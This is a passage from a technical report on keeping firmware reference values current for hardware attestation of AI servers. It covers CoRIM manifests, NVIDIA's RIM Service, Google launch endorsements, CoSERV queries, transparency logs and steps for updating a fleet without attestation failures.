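A customer who already trusts the chip's maker may find this acceptable, but it is harder to accept for an outside verifier that relies on the firmware to do a particular job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses on-chip checks that work only while certain firmware is continuously present. If the maker has also signed releases without that firmware, an operator can install one of them and still satisfy a signature rule. A version floor helps only if every release above it includes the monitoring code. The maker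 could also abuse its authority to sign updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a secure way to revoke signing keys appears necessary.

An outside verifier of this kind therefore needs exact hashes for the firmware it relies on. Keeping them current takes little work for GPU firmware. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the verifier would have had to add one new value for the H100. Drivers take much more work, with about ten releases a year in one branch. Establishing what the file behind each hash does is harder, and an outside verifier can't do that for proprietary firmware without the maker's help.

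Another approach is to change who has to sign. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor beside the AI chip that would install an update only if it had valid signatures from enough different parties. A whole-system update might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. If every update must have the outside verifier's signature, the verifier sees each release before any chip runs it, so checking signatures gives it nearly the same assurance as checking against a list of exact hashes. However, urgent security fixes also have to wait for that signature.

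The same proposal includes a version floor that the chip would enforce itself. The chip would need a periodic licence to keep running, and each licence would specify the lowest version allowed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring updates, for example every three months, and blocking any chip that misses one. Either measure would remove old signed releases from service. But with quarterly updates, a verifier that uses exact hashes would need at least four new measurements a year.

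### A rule for each component

A verifier can apply different rules to different parts of a machine. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, part of the documentation for its Confidential Consortium Framework, describes a service that combines exact hashes with signatures. Before a new machine can join, the policy that determines what software its containers may run must match a hash on the service's list. The small virtual machine underneath, which Microsoft maintains, needs only a signed statement of its measurement from an issuer the service already trusts, so Microsoft can update it without any change to the list. If the customer changes the application, the service's members must add a new hash before machines running the new version can join.

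Rules can also apply together to one component. A signature combined with a floor rejects the intruder's unsigned change and the flawed release 1.1, though not the maker's hidden addition. For an outside verifier of an AI server, a reasonable division might be:

| Part of the server | Rule | What the verifier must receive |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Exact hash | A new hash for each version, about one a year for the H100 |
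| GPU driver, if the verifier relies on it | Exact hash | About ten new hashes a year for each branch |
| Processor microcode and security firmware | Signature and SVN floor | A new number about twice a year |
| Files of the host's operating system | A signature on each file, and a list of withdrawn versions | New keys and withdrawals only |
| Monitoring software that the verifier wrote or reviewed | Exact hash of a build from known source | A new hash and the matching source code |

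The CoRIM format can carry values from several providers. In *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) prefer that each component's values come from whoever knows that component best.

A loose rule for one component can undermine a strict rule for another. The GPU signs its own measurements, so a compromised host cannot forge a good hash for the GPU's firmware. Monitoring software on the host lacks this protection. If the verifier accepts any signed kernel, a malicious signed kernel could let the monitoring software start with the correct hash and then alter the software in memory. The kernel therefore needs an exact hash too, even if the thousands of ordinary files around it do not.

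## Writing and signing reference values in CoRIM

Someone has to write the expected hash or minimum version that a verifier checks a component against into a file and sign it. This file is called a reference integrity manifest (RIM), and it normally covers one firmware or software release. CoRIM is the IETF's draft format for RIMs, and its current version is draft-12, dated 1 November 2026.

### Inside a CoRIM file

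A CoRIM file uses CBOR, a compact binary encoding, and its parts are nested. The table shows an invented manifest for release 1.2 of a server's boot firmware, from the outermost layer inwards.

| Layer | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Signature | The server maker's signature, with its name and the signing algorithm |
| Identifier | boot-firmware-1.2 |
| Profile | The maker's published rules for manifests of this kind |
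| Validity period | Until 31 December 2027 |
| Module tag | One tag for the boot firmware, tag version 0 |
| Triple: environment | Boot firmware of server model X |
| Triple: expected measurement | The SHA-256 hash of release 1.2 |

The signature covers everything in the manifest. A manifest can also be sent unsigned over a secure connection, in which case the verifier attributes it to the authenticated sender. This could suit an operator that sends values from its own build system to its own verifier.

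Beneath the signature, only the identifier and at least one tag are compulsory. The identifier distinguishes this manifest from the issuer's others.

A profile adapts CoRIM to a kind of device, for example by making some optional fields compulsory. Birkholz and colleagues require a verifier to reject the whole manifest if it does not recognise the profile, and any change to a profile creates a new one with a new identifier. A maker that revises its profile along with a firmware release can therefore cause false alarms even if the manifest arrives on time.

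The validity period is the time in which the signer promises to keep information about the manifest's status up to date. Once the period ends, the verifier must discard the manifest, and every server on that release starts to fail verification even though the server hasn't changed. Leaving out the end date avoids this, but an old release with a known flaw can then stay on the list indefinitely. A provider that sets end dates has to reissue manifests for every release still in service, not just the newest.

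The tags hold the content. A module tag (CoMID) describes hardware or firmware, and a software tag (CoSWID) describes software. A tag list (CoTL) names other tags that the verifier should treat as active. If the verifier's owner chooses to require tag lists, the verifier ignores every tag until a list activates it, and each list takes effect completely or not at all. This is useful when one package updates several parts. For example, NVIDIA's package for the switch tray's board controller also includes an FPGA image, and the verifier will not start accepting the new controller firmware while it still lacks the value for the FPGA.

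A module tag contains triples, which are statements that relate one thing to another. A reference values triple relates an *environment*, an identifiable part of a machine, to the measurements expected of it. The environment can be a class, such as every network card of one model, or a single card with its own identifier. Each measurement can have a key, often its number in the device's own report, so that the verifier compares the right pair of hashes. Other triples carry endorsements, list device keys or describe how the parts of a machine fit together.

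### Matching evidence and recording who vouched for it

The draft includes a reference procedure for using these files. The verifier keeps a working record of claims about the machine and notes the source of each one. It proceeds as follows:

1. It gathers the manifests and discards any that have expired, that an authorised source has revoked, or whose signature does not lead back to a key it trusts. It takes no further manifests until the appraisal is over, so one that arrives a moment late counts only at the next check.
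2. It checks the evidence and enters the device's claims in the record, with the device as their source.
3. It compares each reference values triple with those claims, looking first for the same environment and then for the same measurements. If everything in the triple matches, it enters the claims a second time, with the reference value provider as their source. The evidence is then *corroborated*.
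4. It turns to the endorsements. Where an endorsement's conditions hold, it enters the endorsed claim with the endorser as its source.
5. It applies the owner's policy to the finished record and gives a verdict. The draft leaves this step to each verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues work through an example with an invented maker, Acme, and an invented certifier. Acme's manifest has two triples for one firmware component, with hashes that begin 9a27 and a3fe. The certifier's manifest has an endorsement that applies only to 9a27. A device reports 9a27, and the record ends up with three entries:

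| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The component's hash is 9a27… | The device |
| The component's hash is 9a27… | Acme |
| The device has a security certification with a stated number | The certifier |

The device also reports its own unique identifier, which is in neither manifest. The comparison ignores anything in the evidence that isn't in the triple, so one manifest can serve every device of the same model.

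Suppose the device now updates to the firmware whose hash is a3fe. Acme's second triple matches, but the certifier's condition no longer holds, so the record has only two entries. The device passes a policy that requires only Acme's corroboration but fails one that also requires the certification. That failure is a false alarm if the new firmware is sound and the certifier has not evaluated it yet.

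An unknown hash causes no error in this procedure. The triples fail to match, so nothing new goes into the record and the device's claim remains uncorroborated. The owner's policy therefore has to require corroboration explicitly, or the verifier could pass a device based only on its own claim.

Two parts of the procedure are still unclear, and both affect updates. The first is what the verifier copies in step 3. Under the rule, it copies the device's whole list of measurements for that environment, but in the worked example it copies only the measurement that matched. If a new release made a device report a sixth measurement and the triple listed only five, a verifier following the literal rule would attribute the sixth value to the maker, though the maker never vouched for it. It is safer to copy only the measurements that matched.

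The other concerns endorsements. In the current text, an endorsement's conditions can match either the device's own claims or the corroborated ones, so a certifier's endorsement can still attach to a firmware hash that the maker has dropped. A note in the draft questions whether this matching rule is right. An owner who wants approval from both the maker and the certifier should write a policy that requires both.

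### The fields that matter when releases are frequent

A triple can describe firmware by its hash (the *digest* field), its version, its security version number (SVN), or a combination of these. The choice determines which later releases will match. In the next table, releases 1.2 and 1.3 have SVN 5, as before, and a new release, 1.4, fixes a security flaw and has SVN 6. The device reports its firmware's hash, version and SVN.

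| What the provider writes | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of 1.2 | Match | No match | No match |
| Version "1.2" | Match | No match | No match |
| SVN 5 | Match | Match | No match |
| Minimum SVN 5 | Match | Match | Match |
| Hash of 1.2 and minimum SVN 5, in one triple | Match | No match | No match |
| SHA-256 hashes of 1.2 and 1.3, in one digest field | No match | No match | No match |
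| Hashes of 1.2 and 1.3, in separate triples | Match | Match | No match |

The version field is poorly suited to setting a minimum version. Version schemes differ and most define no order, so the verifier can test only whether two versions are equal. An SVN can be written as a plain number, which the device must match exactly, or as a minimum, which it must equal or exceed. If a provider writes a plain 5 instead of a minimum of 5, servers will fail verification as soon as they install the next security fix.

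All the conditions in a triple apply together, so adding a hash to a version floor cancels the benefit of the floor. Adding a field that the device does not report is worse, because the triple then cannot match at all. A provider should not put a version number in a triple only for information.

The digest field accepts a list so that it can hold hashes of the same file by different algorithms, such as SHA-256 and SHA-512. If the list contains two SHA-256 values, the verifier must treat the comparison as failed. A provider that adds the new release's SHA-256 hash beside the old one therefore causes false alarms for both releases.

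Draft-12 of CoRIM requires a separate triple for each acceptable state, except in compact forms such as a minimum SVN, which cover several states by design. Until recently the draft was ambiguous, and several measurements in one triple could mean either alternative states of one component or the expected states of several components. If a machine had only one of two listed hashes, a verifier that read them as alternatives would accept it, while one that required both would reject it. In *Re: CoRIM signing*, an email exchange with Yogesh Deshpande of Arm, one of the draft's editors, O'Donoghue (2026) called this ambiguity "a recipe for interoperability problems in future". Deshpande replied that draft-11 would settle the matter.

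The rule also affects the size of the manifest. If a provider puts the measurements of several components in one triple, the number of triples multiplies as the number of combined hashes does, so it is better to write one triple for each version of each component.

Providers also make mistakes in the manifests themselves, and the *tag version* tracks corrections. It usually starts at 0 and increases when the provider reissues a tag for the same firmware release, perhaps to add a missing hash or fix a link. It is independent of the firmware version. A corrected tag for release 1.2 keeps its identifier and gets a higher tag version, while release 1.3 gets a new tag.

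A tag can also link to another tag, using *supplements* if it adds information about the same module or *replaces* if it corrects an error. The verifier must disregard a tag that has been replaced. The *replaces* link is easy to misuse. If the provider marks the tag for a new release as replacing the one for the old release, the verifier discards the old reference values, and every server that has not yet updated fails verification.

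When a flaw is found in an old release, the provider can use an endorsement instead. A *conditional endorsement series* is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with a claim, and the verifier adds only the claim for the first condition that matches. The draft's example attaches a vulnerability's catalogue number to version 1.0 and the claim "none" to version 2.0. The verifier can then recognise a server on version 1.0 as authentic but vulnerable, and the owner's policy can allow a week for the update before failing the server. Support for this type of triple is recommended but optional, so a provider cannot assume that every verifier will apply it.

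### NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 manifest

Published manifests do not always use these fields. A page on the IETF wiki analyzes the manifest for firmware 28.39.4082 of NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card, downloaded in April 2025 from the company's online service for reference values. The signed file is only 667 bytes long, including a 96-byte signature.

The CoRIM contains one module tag with one reference values triple, which lists five measurements numbered nearly as they are in the card's own report. The first is a four-byte value, 00000001. NVIDIA does not document its meaning for this card, but on the related BlueField-3 it would indicate version 1.0.0 of the firmware configuration. The other four are SHA-512 hashes. Because all five are in one triple, the verifier cannot corroborate any of them if one differs on the card, and it has to compare the values separately to find the one that changed.

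The triple identifies its environment only by the vendor name, "NVIDIA", with no class identifier for the ConnectX-7. Software has to extract the product and firmware version from the text of the manifest and tag identifiers. A verifier that holds manifests for many NVIDIA products cannot select the ConnectX-7 triples by environment, and an adapter for CoSERV, a standard way to query for reference values, would have to invent an identifier. Draft-12 also requires the class fields together to form a name that is very unlikely to match another, and a vendor name alone does not meet that requirement. The risk of accepting the wrong product is small because all five values would also have to match.

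The triple has only one of the fields useful for frequent releases, the digest. It gives no version or SVN, and the tag has no tag version, so a verifier cannot build a version floor from this manifest. The file also has no profile and no validity period. The signing certificate runs from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so a verifier probably has to keep its own list of withdrawn releases to stop accepting this firmware before then. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate, but that would presumably invalidate every other manifest signed with the same key.

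The file links to the certificate from inside the signed content, so a verifier that does not already have the certificate must read that content before it can check the signature. The wiki page recommends the more usual arrangement of putting the whole certificate chain in the signature's header.

The file's outer layout is also out of date. In CBOR, a numbered tag can mark the type of data that follows (these tags are unrelated to CoRIM's module tags). IETF's *CoRIM* (2022), an early version of the draft, put tag 500 around every manifest and tag 502 around a signed one. Draft-07 removed both, but NVIDIA's file still had them, and the wiki's instructions include removing them before passing the file to a current tool.

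Stripping them is harmless because they are outside the signature. NVIDIA's file also lacks tag 501 at the start of the signed content, where draft-12 places it. Inserting the tag would change the signed bytes and invalidate the signature, so only NVIDIA can produce a fully conforming file.

Keeping reference values current therefore includes keeping up with changes to the format. If a verifier cannot parse a manifest, the server fails verification even when the manifest contains the right hash. CoRIM has no field for the draft number the file follows, so a verifier has to infer the layout from the file itself. It may also need to support old layouts for as long as it accepts firmware whose manifests use them.

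### The older TCG format

The ConnectX-7 was the only product in NVIDIA's service with a CoRIM manifest when the IETF page was written. The others, including GPU firmware and GPU drivers, used an older format from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that also specifies the TPM. TCG manifests build on Software Identification (SWID) tags, which are XML files originally meant to track installed software.

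CoRIM and the older SWID-based format both let a maker sign a list of expected measurements for one release. CoRIM adds a common way to combine statements from several organisations, with rules for matching them and recording their sources. Its files are also smaller because they use binary CBOR instead of XML text. CoRIM keeps part of the older approach through its CoSWID tags, which are a compact version of SWID and can be linked to an environment by a triple.

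A verifier for a whole AI server needs to read both TCG manifests and CoRIM, at least while the network card's values come in one format and the GPU's in the other. Converting a TCG manifest to CoRIM in advance would simplify the comparison, but the maker's signature covers only the original file. Whoever converts it has to sign the result, and the verifier then has to trust the converter as well as the maker.

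### Who signs

The documentation for a manifest-writing tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a CoRIM as published by a device's vendor. The CoRIM draft also allows distributors and device owners to issue them, so a fleet operator can sign manifests for the software it builds. Whoever creates a manifest must sign it, and other organisations may add their signatures to the same file.

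The verifier must check at least the creator's signature, but the verifier's owner can require others. An outside verifier could refuse any GPU firmware manifest that lacks a second signature from a reviewer it trusts. The maker could still release the firmware, but servers running it would fail verification until the reviewer had signed.

Several signatures can also come from a single organisation. O'Donoghue, of the chip maker Qualcomm, describes a manufacturer with four groups of customers. One group requires ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and another wants ML-DSA together with an older method. A third cannot yet process ML-DSA, and some Chinese customers need a Chinese method. With single signatures, the manufacturer would have to issue four copies of every manifest, identical except for the signature. Deshpande first suggested countersignatures, an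 existing way to add signatures to a signed file. O'Donoghue objected that a countersignature means another party has witnessed the file, whereas here the same owner signs in several ways. Birkholz and colleagues still allowed only single signatures in their working copy of June 2026, but draft-12 allows both single and multiple signatures.

An independent reviewer can issue its own manifest instead of signing the maker's. Its endorsement then applies only to the firmware hash it examined, as the certifier's does in the Acme example. The maker vouches that the hash belongs to its release, and the reviewer separately vouches for what it found in the code.

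The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme that fits this pattern, called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Approved security firms examine a device's firmware and sign a short report that identifies the reviewed version by its hash. Outside verifiers that cannot read proprietary firmware have few other ways to learn anything about the code behind a hash.

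However, a review covers only the version the firm examined. If the policy requires a review of every version, review time adds to the publication lag. That may be acceptable for the H100's firmware, which rarely changes. It would be much harder to accept for a GPU driver, unless the reviewer could examine just the changes and finish before the rollout began.

### A standard still in draft

Draft-12 is in working group last call, the final round of comments among the IETF participants who developed it. The group intends it to become a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, but has not yet sent it to the IETF's steering group for approval. The draft will expire on 5 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

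Reviewers have mostly questioned the CoRIM draft's length and readiness for use rather than its basic design. In the IETF's *Shepherd writeup* (2025), the shepherd, a volunteer who guides the draft through the IETF process, judged it necessary and well designed, but also long and "quite complex/tedious". Nearly all its implementers were also its authors, and the shepherd thought another implementation would help. Salz (2025), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, found that version ready apart from minor corrections.

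The main operational concern came in January 2026, when Fioccola (2026), in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*, recommended adding a section on deploying and managing CoRIM, including possible backward compatibility problems. The archived email thread contains no reply. Draft-12 outlines its structure in the introduction, as Fioccola also suggested, but it still has no section on operations. The ConnectX-7 manifest shows why one would be useful, since the draft has no general instructions for verifiers that receive files in an older layout.

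Available software is behind the draft too. Draft-12 lists one open-source project, Veraison, and describes its implementation as alpha quality and compatible with draft-06. Draft-06 predates the removal of the outer tags, the rule on separate triples and the option of several signatures. The entry may be out of date, because volunteers supply this information and the IETF does not check it. Slides for an IETF meeting list further changes that followed review comments, including a substantial rewrite of the matching procedure and support for signing a manifest's hash instead of the manifest.

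An operator or maker can use CoRIM now, but it should agree on a specific draft and profile with whoever runs each verifier that will read its files. It should also test every manifest on those verifiers before the first server installs the release. A useful test includes one machine on the new release and one on the old, because a misplaced hash or a wrong "replaces" link can make the machine on the old release fail.

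## Delivering new reference values to verifiers

A correctly signed manifest prevents false alarms only once the verifier has a copy. The provider can push each new manifest to the verifier or publish a catalogue that the verifier polls. The verifier can also look up unfamiliar hashes when machines report them. Alternatively, each machine can carry a signed statement of its expected values and send it with the evidence.

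A manifest's signature protects its contents on every route, so an intermediate server cannot forge a value. The routes differ in how much delay they add, what must be online during a check, and what else the verifier must trust.

| Route | Delay after publication | What must be online during a check | What the verifier trusts besides the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pushes values | Usually seconds | Nothing | Every account that may submit values |
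| Verifier polls a catalogue | Up to one polling interval, plus any caching | Nothing, while the stored data is valid | The catalogue to be complete and current |
| Verifier looks up an unknown hash | One request | The lookup service, for each new hash | The service to stop offering withdrawn releases, unless the verifier has another source for withdrawals |
| Machine carries signed values | None | Nothing | A separate source for withdrawals |

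None of these routes makes up for late publication. If servers install a release on Monday and the maker signs its manifest on Thursday, the publication lag is at least three days, whichever route is used.

### Pushing values into the verifier

Veraison, the open-source project that implements CoRIM, has a provisioning service for this purpose. Makers and other suppliers submit CoRIM files to it, and Veraison extracts and stores the reference values, endorsements and keys.

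Arm's *Introduction to Endorsements* describes one submission for a simulated Arm platform. A script takes a sample of the platform's evidence, turns its measurements into a CoRIM file, logs in to Veraison and sends the file. Veraison then stores one public key and 14 reference values, 13 for firmware and configuration components and one for the platform's overall configuration.

The tutorial takes two shortcuts that would be dangerous in a real fleet. The CoRIM file is unsigned, so Veraison relies entirely on the login, and anyone who steals the submitter's password can add the hash of malicious firmware. The script also copies the reference values from the platform's own evidence. If an intruder had already altered that machine, its hashes would become reference values anyway. An operator should take the hashes from its build system instead.

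Pushing new reference values to the verifier works best when one operator runs both the build system and the verifier. The operator can wait for the verifier to confirm that it has stored the new value before updating the first server. Pushing is less practical for a chip maker with thousands of customers, which would need an account on every verifier and would have to detect and retry each failed submission.

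Withdrawing a value can be harder than adding one. Veraison's interface originally only let users submit values. A proposed code change would let them list and delete stored values too, but a reviewer asked for revisions because callers would have had to know how Veraison's database labels its entries internally. Without a delete function, the verifier's owner has to exclude old releases some other way, such as with a policy rule.

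### Polling NVIDIA's RIM Service

NVIDIA publishes its manifests through the RIM Service, which opened to the public in August 2023. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes it as a central repository that saves customers from maintaining their own. The master copy is also kept outside the customer's systems, so an intruder there cannot tamper with it.

The service offers two main requests. One returns a list of identifiers, each naming a product and a version. For example, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 is a driver for the chip in the H100. The other takes an identifier and returns the manifest, its SHA-256 hash, its format and the time of its last update. To keep its list current, a verifier can:

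1. download the identifiers and compare them with its previous copy;
2. fetch the manifest for each new identifier;
3. check the signature and the status of the signing certificate;
4. add the new values to its list.

A verifier that checks the catalogue's list every hour finds a new release within an hour of its appearance, and after half an hour on average. Since the identifiers contain version numbers, a verifier can also skip the list and request the manifest for an unfamiliar version when a GPU first reports it.

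The timestamps date from August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. NVIDIA could correct a manifest without changing its identifier, and a verifier that looks only for new identifiers would miss the correction, so verifiers should also recheck the timestamps or hashes of the manifests they already hold.

Ordinary web caches can't use these timestamps. Web servers normally send headers that state how long others may reuse a reply and when its content last changed. In an April 2025 query recorded on the IETF wiki, NVIDIA's service sent no cache headers and put the update time in the body of the reply, where general-purpose caches don't look for it. Without the headers, each cache uses its own rule for how long to keep the reply, so a company's web proxy could give the verifier yesterday's list even if the verifier polls every hour. The verifier can avoid this by asking caches to check with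 NVIDIA before they answer.

NVIDIA has changed the service several times since it added the timestamps. In March 2025 it let users filter the list by manifest format and introduced an optional service key for enterprise customers. In August 2025 it changed how clients send that key, which broke compatibility with older software, and users of its own nvTrust verification tools needed version 2.6.2 or later. A verifier that missed this change could presumably lose access to new manifests and then raise false alarms about drivers that NVIDIA had published on time. The owner should therefore set up an alert for failed polls instead of waiting for servers to fail verification. NVIDIA's listed changes through August 2025 do not include cache headers.

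### Checking GPUs locally

Many customers have the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) run the comparison for them. They send it the GPU's evidence, and it compares the evidence with the RIM Service's values and returns a signed verdict. Intel (2026) describes how its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, uses NRAS when a customer asks for a joint check of a processor and its GPUs. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NRAS is unavailable, the customer gets no verdict on either. If it is slow, the random number that protects against replayed evidence may expire before the check finishes.

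Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which does the comparison without NRAS but still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. Using it removes one live request and means that Intel, rather than NVIDIA, issues the verdict, but the verifier does not get new reference values any sooner.

Certificate status also goes out of date faster than the rest of this data. Verifiers use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. A sample reply from September 2024 in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for exactly one day. A verifier that enforces this limit needs fresh status every day, even when there are no new drivers. If it loses its connection for more than a day, it will start to fail GPUs whose firmware and drivers have not changed.

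For large or isolated sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system, available by agreement, that caches manifests and certificate status. A completely disconnected site still needs some way to bring in fresh data.

NVIDIA's open-source tools can also use a cache. NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0* let users set the addresses of the manifest and certificate services and turn off a check that each certificate reply contains the verifier's own random number. A simple cache would fail that check because a stored reply cannot contain a number the verifier has just chosen. With the check off, someone could replay an old "good" reply after a revocation, until that reply expires.

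It is less clear how often to refresh a cache. The user request *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS* says that NVIDIA documents no recommended interval, and asks who should control the cache, since stale revocation data could hide a withdrawn certificate. The licence terms of NVIDIA (2026) set no maximum interval, but they require a customer that caches NVIDIA's data for its own users to publish how often it refreshes the cache, warn those users that NVIDIA may update more often, and pass on revocations promptly. The customer also must not stop its users from using NVIDIA's services directly.

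An outside verifier should fetch manifests and revocation data directly from NVIDIA or run its own cache, rather than depend on a cache run by the operator it is checking. The operator could not forge a manifest, but it could delay news of a revocation. Using NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS) instead would let NVIDIA see what the verifier is checking, because NVIDIA collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities through the service.

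### Google's lookup by measurement

Google provides signed files, called launch endorsements, for its confidential virtual machines. It names each file after the measurement, so verifiers don't need a catalogue to find the right one. A verifier fetches the file that matches the machine's evidence, then checks that the signature leads back to Google's root certificate and that the signed file includes the measurement.

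One firmware build has many valid measurements, because the hardware also measures part of the virtual machine's configuration. For AMD SEV-SNP, Google Cloud lists a separate measurement for each number of virtual processors. For Intel TDX, the measurement depends on the amount of memory and on whether the firmware accepts all of it before the operating system starts. For example, a build that Google offered with eight processor counts, ten memory sizes and both memory-acceptance settings would have 8 SEV-SNP measurements and up to 10 × 2 = 20 TDX measurements. A verifier that looks up each measurement as it arrives needs only the ones its own machines report.

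This method removes the publication lag as long as Google uploads the file before it starts the first machine on the new firmware, because the first lookup then succeeds. With polling, Google would have to upload the file at least one polling interval before starting that machine. A verifier should not store a "not found" reply for long, because if a machine starts before the upload, the stored reply would keep the false alarm going after the file is available.

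An endorsement, like any signed file, stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the build. Even if Google deletes the endorsement, a verifier that already has a copy will keep accepting the build. The file contains a signing date and an SVN but has no expiry field.

The verifier therefore still needs a minimum SVN or a list of withdrawn measurements. It could also reject endorsements signed more than, say, a year ago, but then a build Google hadn't changed for a year would fail.

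The virtual machine may also carry the endorsement. SEV-SNP has a mechanism for giving certificates to a virtual machine, and Google may include the endorsement among them. The machine can then send it with the evidence, and the verifier needs only Google's root certificate and its own policy. This works offline and adds no lag.

A dishonest host cannot edit the endorsement or attach it to a different measurement, but it can leave it out, which causes a false alarm, or start an old, flawed build and supply the genuine endorsement for that build. The host has no reason to tell the verifier that Google has withdrawn the build, so minimum versions and withdrawal lists have to reach the verifier by another route.

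### CoSERV, a common query format

NVIDIA and Google each deliver reference values in their own way, so a verifier that covers several makers' parts needs software for each maker. According to an IETF wiki page, there was no standard way for verifiers to request these values. Veraison had, however, already published an interface for pushing them. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format, CoSERV, for the requests and replies.

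A verifier can ask for a particular manifest by its identifier, or for everything that applies to a kind of device. The second query is more useful after an update, when the verifier may not know the new manifest's identifier. It states:

- whether the verifier wants reference values, endorsements or keys;
- which devices it is asking about, either by class (such as all cards of one model), by group or individually;
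- whether it wants a combined answer, the original signed manifests, or both.

The third choice is for *aggregators*, services that collect values from several makers. A verifier can rely on the aggregator's combined answer alone or also check it against the originals. An outside verifier should ask for the originals, because a dishonest aggregator could otherwise add a value that the maker never issued. Even then, an aggregator that fails can cut the verifier off from every maker at once.

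CoSERV is designed to work well with caches. Its queries contain no timestamp, so two verifiers that make the same query send the same bytes, and a shared cache can give both the same stored reply. Each reply repeats the query. Wherever an untrusted cache might be involved, the reply must carry a signature covering both the query and the result, so that the verifier can detect a reply to a different query. Every reply has an expiry time, which cannot be later than the end of a manifest's validity period.

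Caching can still delay a new release. In one of the draft's examples, a shared cache may keep a reply for an hour. If it stores the reply at 12:00 and the maker adds a new hash at 12:01, verifiers can keep receiving the old list until 13:00. CoSERV lets a verifier request a fresh reply, and a verifier that receives an unknown hash should do so before it records a failure. The provider may also be able to have its cache operator delete the old reply, which would help most with urgent withdrawals.

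Pardue (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-coserv-07*, judged the proposal "Not ready", mainly because of its caching design. One problem is that a shared cache answers repeated queries faster, so an outsider could test device identifiers and learn which devices others are checking. An outside verifier can reduce this risk by asking about a class of devices, or by keeping queries about individual machines out of shared caches.

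A cache can ask the server whether a stored reply has changed, and download it again only if it has. But CoSERV replies contain an expiry time and usually a signature, and both may differ each time the server prepares a reply, even when the reference values are the same. If the server detects changes by hashing the whole reply, the cache may have to download it again every time, which could undo much of the benefit of caching. Pardue also points out that if a server gives no caching instructions, a cache may decide for itself how long to keep a reply, as can happen with NVIDIA's service.

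Draft-07 of CoSERV is still a working-group document and will expire on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Veraison has a prototype. In *CoSERV*, Howard described a March 2026 demonstration that fetched values for Arm's confidential-computing platform and could run offline while its stored replies were valid. Changes to Arm's formats later broke compatibility, and the developers had the demonstration working again in July, but IETF (2026) lists support for a new type of query as experimental. An operator can test CoSERV now but will still need NVIDIA's own interface for GPU manifests.

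### Public logs of releases

With any of these routes, a maker could sign a special release for one customer and show its hash to nobody else. A public append-only log makes this much harder to hide. The maker adds the hash of every release to the log, and verifiers reject any release that is not in it. Anyone can read the log, and removing or changing an entry leaves evidence.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers two hashes below it. For four releases with hashes L₁ to L₄, the top hash, or root, is

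R = H(H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄)).

The log's operator signs R. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies L₄ and H(L₁ ‖ L₂). The verifier hashes release 3 to get L₃, combines it with L₄, combines the result with H(L₁ ‖ L₂), and checks that it gets R. With about 1,000 releases, the proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. A machine can include the proof with its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to contact the log during each check. Another short proof shows that a newer root still includes all the entries under an older one.

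Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it said it would log the measurements of all the code running on these servers. A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running software in the log. Apple must therefore log a release before any server can use it, which removes the publication lag.

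Apple also said it would publish the software image of each release for researchers to inspect, within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant updates were available, whichever came first. A release can therefore be in use before outsiders have examined it. If Apple logged a malicious release, users' devices could still trust it, but researchers would have a permanent record of its hash and could later examine the image or ask why Apple had not published it.

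A log also needs outsiders to monitor it, because its operator could try to keep one version for the public and another for a targeted customer. Each version would look consistent on its own, so the outsiders have to compare the signed roots that different users receive. The log keeps old releases permanently, so withdrawals need a separate mechanism. The maker can add an entry that marks a release as withdrawn, but verifiers must then check for such entries as well as for proof that the release was logged.

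NVIDIA's RIM Service is an ordinary catalogue rather than a transparency log. The list of identifiers in the April 2025 reply had a timestamp but no cryptographic link to earlier lists, so a customer could not tell from that list alone whether NVIDIA had removed an entry or was showing someone else a different list. Outside verifiers can get part of the benefit of a log by saving every list and manifest hash they receive and comparing them with one another.

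## Updating a fleet without causing attestation failures

Whichever route the new values take, they must reach every verifier before the first server installs the release. The old values must stay until the last server has left the old release. That gives six steps:

1. Compute the new values from the finished build. If someone computes them earlier and then rebuilds the firmware, the list will hold the hash of a file that no server runs. For purchased firmware the maker does this, and the operator should compare the maker's values with one test machine.
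2. Sign and publish them. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a specific error for a missing manifest, which the attestation service sends instead of a verdict, and NVIDIA advises against using a driver or firmware version that keeps producing it.
3. Confirm that every verifier has the values and can use them. Without this step, the first updated servers may fail because of a stale cache or an unreadable manifest, and the operator will waste time looking for a fault in the release.
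4. Update a small group of servers that covers every hardware variant and configuration. An operator that starts with the whole fleet discovers a wrong hash when every server fails.
5. Widen the rollout while the verifier accepts both releases. If the old value goes first, every server still waiting for the update fails.
6. Withdraw the old value once no server needs it. If nobody does this, the old release passes indefinitely. A count of zero servers on the old release can mislead, because machines that are switched off or in repair don't report and may come back with the old firmware.

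Changing a signing key can cause attestation failures, just as changing a hash can. NVIDIA signs its network-card manifests with a product certificate that chains through an intermediate certificate to a root. A verifier that trusts the root can accept a new product certificate without a change to its settings, but a verifier that stores only the current product certificate will reject the first manifest signed with its replacement.

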